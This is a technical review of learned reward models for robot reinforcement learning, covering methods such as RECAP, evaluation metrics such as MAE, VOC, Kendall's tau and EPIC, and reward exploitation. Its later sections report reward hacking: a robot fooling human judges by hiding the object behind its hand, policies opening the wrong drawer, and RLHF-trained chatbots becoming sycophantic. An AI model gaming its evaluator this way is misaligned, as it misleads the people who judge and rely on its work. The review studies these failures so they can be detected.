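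DSRL raised a robot arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 to 9 out of 10 after about 40 attempts, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm that started from the same demonstrations never succeeded. DSRL also improved $\pi_0$, a general-purpose policy with 3.3 billion parameters. Its success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 after 80 attempts, and its success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19 out of 20 after 65 attempts.

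The small network can only choose among actions that the frozen policy already produces for some $w$, so the method works only if that policy sometimes does the task. This restriction probably also gives some protection against a faulty reward, because the robot keeps moving roughly as the demonstrators did. *OGPO* (2026) removes the restriction by fine-tuning the whole policy.

### Learning from recorded attempts

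A learned reward can also improve a policy without any new practice, by sorting a mixed collection of good and bad recordings. This is *offline* reinforcement learning. It usually relies on the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better things went after that action than one would have expected beforehand. With a value function $V$ that predicts the total reward still to come, the advantage over the next $N$ steps is

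$$A(o_t,a_t)=r_t+\dots+r_{t+N-1}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

A score can be used to weight recorded actions during training. GVL and TOPReward do this with weights that depend exponentially on the change in estimated progress. Filtering is the crudest version, since it gives whole recordings a weight of 1 or 0. Liang and colleagues also used Robometer for filtering, and to retrieve useful demonstrations from a larger collection. Offline training can also come before practice on the robot. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* explains that ReWiND's policy first trained on demonstrations scored by the reward model, then continued training on the robot.

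Weighting and filtering make little use of bad recordings, so the policy gets little information about which actions to avoid.

### $\pi^*_{0.6}$: telling the policy which actions were good

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, keep all the data and add a label to each action instead. They work at the company Physical Intelligence, and their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Their method, RECAP, repeats this cycle:

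1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the attempts so far. Each step costs 1 and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so the value of a moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.
3. The value function supplies the advantage of each recorded action, looking 50 steps ahead. At 50 commands per second, that is one second.
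4. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Expert corrections always count as positive.
5. The policy trains to reproduce all the recorded actions, with this text as an extra input. On the robot, the text is always "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps are left, and 50 steps later it predicts 240. The advantage is $-50-240+300=10$, because the robot is ten steps further along than first predicted. If the second prediction is 270 instead, the advantage is $-20$. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but was slow, they lowered the share to about 10 percent.

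Bayes' rule explains why the label improves the policy. Suppose the recordings contain grasp A 70 percent of the time and grasp B 30 percent, and the label is positive for 20 percent of the A grasps and 80 percent of the B grasps. Among actions with a positive label, B's share is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.63.$$

A policy that has learned to imitate the positive actions will therefore choose B 63 percent of the time instead of 30. Training omits the label 30 percent of the time, so the network also learns the ordinary mixture of grasps. The robot can then exaggerate the difference between its predictions with and without the label. Doubling the label's effect would raise B's share to 87 percent. Amin and colleagues use this sparingly, because strong settings can make the robot move too aggressively.

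The value function shares some of the weaknesses of other time-based measures, since it treats whatever usually takes a long time as far from the goal. But it trains on the robot's own failures as well as on successes, so it can learn which situations tend to end badly. A person, rather than the value function, judges whether an attempt succeeded.

The tasks were making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled the model's successes per hour on espresso and a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with training on demonstrations alone. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

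These gains come partly from the expert corrections. Two experiments left the corrections out. In the first, successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50 percent over two rounds of 300 attempts each. In the second, a shirt counted as correctly folded only if the collar was centred and faced up, and the shirt started in a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

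On the T-shirt and shorts task, the labels also led to far more successes per hour than exponential weighting or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did with the same data. Policies trained with weighting succeeded reasonably often but were slow. The advantage over weighting may not hold everywhere. In a 2026 comparison by another group, RECAP without human corrections succeeded 61.3 percent of the time and weighting 60.0 percent.

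RECAP still needs people to label outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also updates the policy only between rounds of data collection. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this kind of schedule as useful because researchers can test each new policy on the robot before using it further.

### Doing without the human label

The success label is the easiest part to automate, at least in principle. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) train one model on demonstrations to copy the actions and to predict how many steps remain until the goal. They then freeze one copy of the model and let another practise. The frozen copy's predictions supply the reward and, on real robots, also determine when the task is done and the attempt ends. Freezing the copy keeps the reward from shifting as the policy learns.

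This removes the person from step 1 of the RECAP cycle, but it also removes an independent check. If the frozen copy wrongly predicts that almost no steps remain, the same error affects both the reward and the success signal. The quality of the underlying model therefore matters a lot. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* reports that, in simulation, pretraining on images and text together made the reward model considerably more useful, especially with few demonstrations.

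*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the 2026 comparison, replaces the expert's corrections with three models pretrained on videos of people. One proposes wrist and hand movements, one predicts how a movement will change the scene, and one estimates how close a scene is to success, regardless of which body is acting. The method then adapts the last two using the robot's own successes and failures.

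When an attempt goes wrong but can still be recovered, the system proposes several corrective movements from that point, predicts the result of each and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It adds that movement to the training data, and the policy then learns from advantage labels much as in RECAP. Across seven real tasks on two robots, average success rose from 40 to 81 percent. On the five tasks in the comparison, the method reached 85.3 percent. Starting from $\pi_{0.5}$, a stronger policy trained on large amounts of robot data, it raised success from 62.7 to 88.0 percent, while RECAP without human corrections reached 68.0 percent.

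RECAP relies on expert corrections to fix large mistakes, so a version without them isn't the method at its best. The results suggest that predicted corrections can take over part of the expert's role. But the system chooses each correction by its predicted outcome, so it can pick a movement that scores well only because the prediction is wrong.

### Or compute the reward in a simulator

Some researchers expect most robot reinforcement learning to avoid these problems by taking place in simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to develop as language models did, first by imitating large amounts of data and then by becoming reliable through reinforcement learning in environments built for it. He thinks having people correct a robot on every new task is untenable. He predicts with "a high degree of confidence" that the winning approach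 will copy real scenes into traditional simulators, train the policy there and return it to the real robot.

The simulator supplies exact object positions, as it did for Eureka and Text2Reward, so the reward function doesn't have to detect success from camera images. Running many attempts is also easy. The value function can use the exact state too, even if the policy will only get camera images. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* course notes explain that this works because the robot needs the value function only during training.

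Simulation has worked well for walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and its robot then walked in the real world without further adjustment. He adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. Companies are trying to make it work for more of them. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one physical task into many simulated variations, though World Labs has a commercial interest in the approach.

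The main objection is that somebody has to build a simulation accurate enough for the task. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that capturing the properties that determine success is itself labour-intensive. The tasks in the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ experiments would be hard to simulate because flattened boxes stuck together and bent, cloth started in many different shapes, and making espresso involved liquids. A simulator can measure exactly how many millilitres reached a cup, but a policy trained on that number will still spill if real water moves differently.

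A learned world model, which predicts from data how a scene will change, can stand in for a hand-built simulator. But *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors to get inflated estimates of its return, and concludes that such models can't replace measurements of what physically happened.

Even with the exact position of every point on a shirt, a program would still need a rule for what counts as "neatly folded". To measure success rates, Amin and colleagues had people judge each attempt on several aspects of quality and combined their answers. A simulator would remove the need to recognise the shirt in an image, but someone would still have to turn those judgements into a formula or learn a reward from them.

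Simulation therefore seems most promising for walking and for handling rigid objects, where the physics is easier to reproduce and success is easy to define. For cloth, cardboard and liquids, the strongest results described here come from practice on real robots. Each round of practice took hundreds of attempts, which is feasible for a company with several robots, and people still had to label the outcomes.

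## Testing a learned reward before training on it

If a policy fails after hours of practice, the cause may be a bad reward or a bad training run, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A policy can also succeed even though its reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained robot goes to A, but if someone later blocks the way there, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Researchers therefore also test the reward itself, usually by scoring recorded attempts and comparing the scores with what they already know about those attempts.

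### Error against human scores

The most direct comparison is with scores from people. If $r_i$ is the human score for attempt $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the model's, the *mean absolute error* (MAE) over $N$ attempts is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|.$$

On RoboReward's scale from 1 to 5, an MAE of 1 means that the model is off by one level on average. Lee and colleagues used this measure to compare 22 models on RoboRewardBench, a test set of 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot, in which a person had checked every label. Some of the results were:

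| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before RoboReward training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

No model was best across all tasks and robots. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one subset and 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one robot's recordings (0.40) but 1.49 on a different set. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot. The ranking is old, since the general-purpose models all date from 2025, but the variation is a reason to test a reward model on one's own robot.

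These errors are larger than they look, because a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2 if the five labels were equally common.

MAE can also be the same for very different mistakes. For example, two models might score a set of imperfect attempts labeled from 1 to 4. One scores every attempt one level too high. The other is right about three quarters of them but gives a perfect 5 to the remaining quarter, which are labeled 1. Both have an MAE of 1, but the first still ranks every attempt correctly, while the second scores the worst attempts highest, so a robot trained on it would learn to fail.

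The source of the test failures also matters. The failures in RoboArena are real, while the rest of the benchmark uses manufactured ones like those in RoboReward's training data. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without manufactured failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. They conclude that manufactured failures help the model generalise to more scenes and robots. However, the model trained on them may only have learned to recognise manufactured failures. RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

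### Agreement with the order of frames

*Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between a model's scores and the frame numbers of a successful video, so it needs no human scores. A VOC of 1 means the scores rise with time, and $-1$ means they fall. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) leaves out all failures and recoveries and uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer with Pearson correlation, which is highest when the scores rise at a steady rate.

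A model that ignores the images and gives frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video the score $t/T$ has a VOC of exactly 1 on every video, whether the robot pours the water, drops the cup or never moves.

An accurate model can have a lower VOC than this clock, so choosing the model with the highest VOC can mean choosing the clock. In the earlier example, the demonstrator looked for a cup for 20 seconds and then took 10 seconds to pick it up. A model whose score stays at 0 during the search and then rises steadily to 1 has a Pearson VOC of 0.78, or 0.84 by rank.

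A low VOC is still a useful warning, as it was for GVL, because a dense reward that doesn't generally rise during successful attempts gives a robot little guidance.

A learned reward may track elapsed time instead of progress on the task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a measure called Cycle-VOC, which reverses the states while time keeps moving forward. A correct score falls as the robot's work is undone, but a score that tracks only time keeps rising. The benchmark has 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks, including some in which the robot makes a mistake and ignores it, repairs it, or tries and fails to repair it. Some models that tracked forward progress well responded poorly when the robot lost progress. Even models with good progress estimates had trouble recognising a successful repair.

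### Ranking failed, partial and successful attempts

*Kendall's tau* measures whether a model ranks different attempts at the same task correctly. People first label the attempts as failed, partly successful or successful. For each pair, one then checks whether the model gives the better attempt a higher final score. With $C$ pairs in the right order, $D$ in the wrong order and $N$ pairs in total,

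$$\tau_a=\frac{C-D}{N}.$$

A tie adds to $N$ but not to $C$ or $D$. With one attempt of each kind there are three pairs, and ordering two correctly and one incorrectly gives a tau of 1/3. The clock gives every attempt a final score of 1, so every pair is a tie and tau is 0. A clock that reports seconds could have a negative tau, since failed attempts often run until time is up and would get the highest scores.

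Robometer compares three versions of its model on scenes not used in training. The last column is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

| Training | VOC | Tau | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons between attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

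(The paper's text gives the last tau as 0.66, but its tables give 0.64.) The three versions have nearly equal VOC, but the first has a much lower tau. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.31 would mean that about 66 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 would mean 82 percent. On one robot arm's recordings, the progress-only version had a VOC of 0.91 and a tau of 0.08, so it followed the order of frames closely but ranked attempts little better than chance. On another arm, the full version had a lower VOC than the progress-only version (0.92 against 0.96) but a much higher tau (0.87 against 0.53).

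VOC sometimes differs clearly between the two versions. The progress-only version's VOC was just 0.20 on a two-armed robot with few recordings. Weighting the six robot setups equally lowers its average VOC to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the full version. Without the two-armed robot, the progress-only and full versions average 0.93 and 0.95 on VOC, and 0.28 and 0.66 on tau.

Liang and colleagues also tested other reward models on these scenes:

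| Model | VOC | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| VLAC 8B | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The second row helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data, because Robometer still beat RoboReward when trained on RoboReward's own training set. Other comparisons are less even, because Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image it was designed to use, and RoboReward had to score single frames although it was trained on whole attempts.

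GPT-5 mini came second on RoboRewardBench, where it scored finished attempts on a five-point scale. It did badly here as part of GVL, where it had to estimate progress for a set of shuffled frames. A model that does well at one kind of judgement may therefore do badly at another.

Tau depends only on final scores, so a model can have a high tau and still score every earlier moment wrongly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them, but their scores during an attempt tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress.

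### Matching videos with instructions

If each video shows only one obvious task, a model can rank attempts correctly in all these tests without using the instruction. An *instruction-video confusion matrix* tests whether the model uses it. Researchers take one successful video for each of several tasks and score every video with every instruction. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal of the table and should have the highest scores. Researchers can summarize the table by calculating the share of each instruction's total score that goes to its own video. With four tasks, that share would be a quarter for the clock.

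This test detects a model that rewards any competent movement, but it misses one that rewards any attempt at the right task, whether or not the robot finishes it. Matching a video to a task is also easier than judging how well the robot did the task. When Liang and colleagues had Robometer choose between two videos, it was right 97.6 percent of the time if the videos showed different tasks and 82.5 percent if they showed better and worse attempts at the same task.

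The mismatches should therefore include close ones, such as the right movement with the wrong cup. Liang, Lin and colleagues built four sets of these from real recordings: a movement that has no effect, an object that ends up in the wrong place, a result the robot achieves and then loses, and a camera view that hides the detail needed to judge the outcome. None of the 27 models indicated when the necessary view was missing. An overall accuracy figure can hide such errors, as in CriticHack, where training against a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

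### Comparing two reward functions directly

In a simulator, where the true reward is available, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because scaling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for going from state $s$ to a random next state with a random action, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(s)$ over random states. EPIC first replaces each reward $R$ with

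$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

Suppose $R$ includes a shaping bonus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Then $m(s)$ also contains $-\Phi(s)$, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels that part of the bonus. The term $\gamma\,m(s')$ contains $-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the bonus. The last term removes the constant that remains.

The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences in scale. The distance is

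$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. On a small grid, a sparse reward and a shaped version of it were at distance 0. Two other rewards had the same best policy as long as every move worked, but their distance was 0.27 because they would lead to different behaviour if the robot could slip off a cliff. Training policies on the grid without slipping would not have revealed this.

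Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards for steering a point around a wall to a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true one on data from an expert and on a mixture of expert and random movement. They then trained new policies on each reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
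| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The distance correctly showed that the two AIRL rewards were poor. Judging the rewards by the policies trained alongside them would have missed this, because those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1.

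The researchers designed Mirage, a flawed reward, to score well on such tests. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so Mirage looks better than any learned reward on expert data. The mixed data include movement around that spot, so testing on them reveals the error.

EPIC guarantees that following the learned reward's best policy loses at most a constant times $K\|R\|D$ in true return. Here $\|R\|$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ is an upper limit on how many times more common any transition is under either reward's best policy than in the comparison data. Mirage's best policy stays where there are few expert data, so $K$ is enormous and the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

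Even with full coverage, a small distance can be misleading if much of the reward depends on chance. Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and the next parcel is red or blue at random. Two rewards both give 100 if the next parcel is red and −100 if it is blue. One also adds 1 for placing the current parcel gently and subtracts 1 for throwing it, and the other does the reverse. Their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01, but the best policy under one is to place parcels gently, and under the other it is to throw them. EPIC's guarantee still holds, because the loss it allows is proportional to the size of the rewards, which are large here. *STARC* (2023) calls a distance "sound" if a small distance ensures a loss that is small compared with the range of possible returns, and proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound.

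EPIC is also hard to use with learned rewards for real robots. Its formula pairs states with random next states, and many of these transitions are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for transitions so unlike its training data. There is also usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a substitute for it to a large set of human labels, but this brings back the work of labelling.

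### Whether low error means a good policy

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that lower error helps. On three simulated tasks, they saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's MAE on held-out attempts, and used each version to train policies until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between lower error and higher success was 0.83, so in a straight-line fit, error would account for about 69 percent of the variation in success.

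Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the test was fairly easy. Most of the reward models were versions of the same network, so they may fail in the same cases. The policies were trained with DSRL, which keeps the robot close to its starting behaviour. RoboReward 8B had a lower benchmark error than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and also led to better policies on the real robot, but comparing two models adds little evidence for the correlation.

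Liang and colleagues ran a similar check for Robometer on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policy learned faster with the version trained with comparisons and failures than with the simpler versions. That version had the highest tau, but on those tasks it also had the highest VOC, so the result doesn't show which measure is the better predictor.

A low MAE can't guarantee a good policy, because MAE is an average over the test attempts and training changes which attempts occur. Suppose the gripper blocks the camera in one of 1,000 test attempts, and the model gives that attempt a 5 instead of a 1. This adds only 0.004 to the MAE, but a policy that maximises the score may learn to block the camera every time, which makes the error 4 on every attempt. No limit on MAE can rule this out on its own, because blocked cameras could be even rarer in the test set and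 the policy would be just as bad.

A guarantee also needs a limit on how much the attempts change. If no kind of attempt becomes more than $K$ times as common as it was in the test set, then

$$\text{error on the new policy's attempts}\ \le\ K\times\text{error on the test set}.$$

With RoboReward 8B's error of 0.67, the right-hand side reaches 4, the largest possible error, when $K$ is about 6. Training can easily change behaviour by more than this factor. In the toy monkey task, success with RoboReward rose from 5 to 50 percent, so successful attempts became ten times as common as under the starting policy.

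This argument is compatible with the correlation of 0.83. It shows that a reward with low error can lead to a bad policy, but in Lee and colleagues' simulations it usually didn't. Their result is a good reason to prefer a model with an error of 0.67 to one with an error of 1.6, at least for filtering recordings or steering a frozen policy. A policy that learns from scratch, however, is freer to find behaviour that no test recording contains. The only way to measure the reward's error on that behaviour is to have people score new attempts while the robot trains.

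## How policies exploit learned rewards

Having people judge new attempts during training helps, but the policy also learns from the judges' mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on such judgements. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a reward network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the network's output. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth.

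The policy could learn to appear to grasp the object without any model of the people judging it. Early in training, the hand moved at random and sometimes covered the object. If people preferred those clips, the reward network learned to score them higher and the policy produced more of them. A real grasp requires the fingers to close at the right place and time, so the robot probably produced the apparent grasp first.

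Training favors high scores, whether a score is high because the attempt was good or because the reward model was wrong. Researchers call the second case reward hacking or reward exploitation. According to *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), the training data barely constrain a reward network's output in situations unlike those it trained on, and it can produce falsely high values there. Suppose a finished task earns 1, every unfamiliar situation should earn 0, and the network's errors in unfamiliar situations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Only about one unfamiliar situation in 2,300 then scores above 1. A test on 100 of them would probably find none, but a robot that can reach 10,000 would have access to about four that score higher than finishing the task.

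### A rising reward without a single success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports severe exploitation when a pretrained vision-language model supplied the reward. The model received the task instruction and the video so far, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The task was to fit a nut over a peg with a simulated robot arm. In five training runs, the robot earned increasing reward but never completed the task. The model often output 1 too early, for example as soon as the gripper had picked up the nut, which is much easier than fitting it over the peg.

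Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites the instruction before the robot starts to practise:

1. Record 3 to 10 demonstrations and mark the moments at which the task is complete.
2. Cut each demonstration into clips that all start at the first frame and end at successively later ones.
3. Show a second vision-language model a demonstration, the current instruction and some clips that the first model misjudged, and have it propose a better instruction.
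4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, and repeat 100 times.

The score of an instruction $p$ is

$$\hat O(p)=\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. In a task where the arm had to move a can, the original instruction led the model to accept every finished clip but also 26.1 percent of the unfinished ones. The best rewritten instruction cut these false positives to zero, while the model accepted only 68.8 percent of the finished clips. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007.

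TPR has a small weight because missed successes harm training less than false positives do. If the model misses three successes in ten, finishing the task still earns more than anything else, whereas a false positive gives the robot an easier way to earn the same reward. But with so little weight on TPR, an instruction that makes the model always answer 0 would score 1.000, almost as much as the best instruction, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times, with different starting points and models, and kept the best result.

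The zero is limited evidence because it was measured on the same three demonstrations that the search used. Those demonstrations also all succeed, so their unfinished clips show good attempts in progress and never a dropped can. The policies' success rates are better evidence. On four simulated tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success by up to 40 percent. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-made success test, though this was only one task with three training runs.

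### The wrong drawer

Counting real successes would have revealed the problem in the nut task. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the number of real successes rises but the policy still learns something wrong. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the arm failed to open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure.

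The researchers started from a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations, and trained it on Robometer's estimate of success at the last frame. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
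|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, using Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 points but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Using the simulator's own measure as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. On the real arm, wrong-object failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points.

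RoboReward 8B had the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. The full procedure that Robometer's developers recommend for practice also had this effect. It ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89 percent of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73 percent of real successes.

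In a second study, which started from a different policy, Luo and colleagues traced the new failures by comparing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five training runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures. Training mostly changed attempts that had previously achieved nothing, and in some of these the robot now opened the wrong drawer.

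### Reweighting by score

A short calculation explains this. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces trajectory $\tau$. Suppose training maximises the average score $r$ minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy:

$$\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\left[r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The constant $\beta$, often called the temperature, sets how much a departure costs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Define

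$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. It is the initial policy with every trajectory reweighted by the exponential of its score.

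The same rule applies to whole groups of trajectories. With invented scores that are constant within each outcome and $\beta=0.5$, the drawer task could look like this:

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Weight $e^{r/0.5}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 31% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 46% |

Each new share is the initial share times its weight, divided by the sum of these products. The share of wrong-object failures grows, even though they score lower than successes, because most of the attempts they replace score only 0.1. If the reward model also gave wrong-object failures 0.1, their share would fall to 11 percent and the share of successes would rise to 36 percent.

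A strong penalty allows the policy to change only a little. In that case, an outcome becomes more common if and only if its average score is above the average of all attempts, here 0.25, even if successes score higher.

With a weak penalty, the highest scores determine the result. Suppose one wrong-object attempt in ten scores 0.95 and the others score about 0.51, which keeps their average at 0.55. At a temperature of 0.5, these scores hardly change the table. At 0.05, each 0.95 attempt has about 1,100 times the weight of a success, and wrong-object failures make up 99 percent of all attempts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same reversal for chatbots that learn to agree with their users.

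Luo and colleagues saw this second pattern when they froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on the simulator's measure reached 54 successes. DSRL also steers a frozen policy through its noise, so it may offer little protection against a faulty reward if the policy already opens the wrong drawer some of the time.

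The formula is only approximate for the policies in the table of drawer results, because their training could also create new behaviour. Still, Luo and colleagues reweighted 512 attempts by the initial policy until their average score matched that of the Robometer policies. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, they measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively.

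### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training, Robometer separated the initial policy's successes from its failures well overall, but it did little better than chance on wrong-object failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures and 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone.

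The overall figure is an average over both kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72, or 17 percent, were wrong-object failures. Against the other 352, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914, so

$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.85.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In the second study, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372 for that comparison), yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

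The model could identify the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers rescored recorded attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for those that had opened the top one. A confusion matrix built from clearly different tasks would not have revealed this error.

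### A check on the initial policy

The reweighting rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so it can help detect a likely problem before training. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. They flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person could label 120 to 512 videos by hand.

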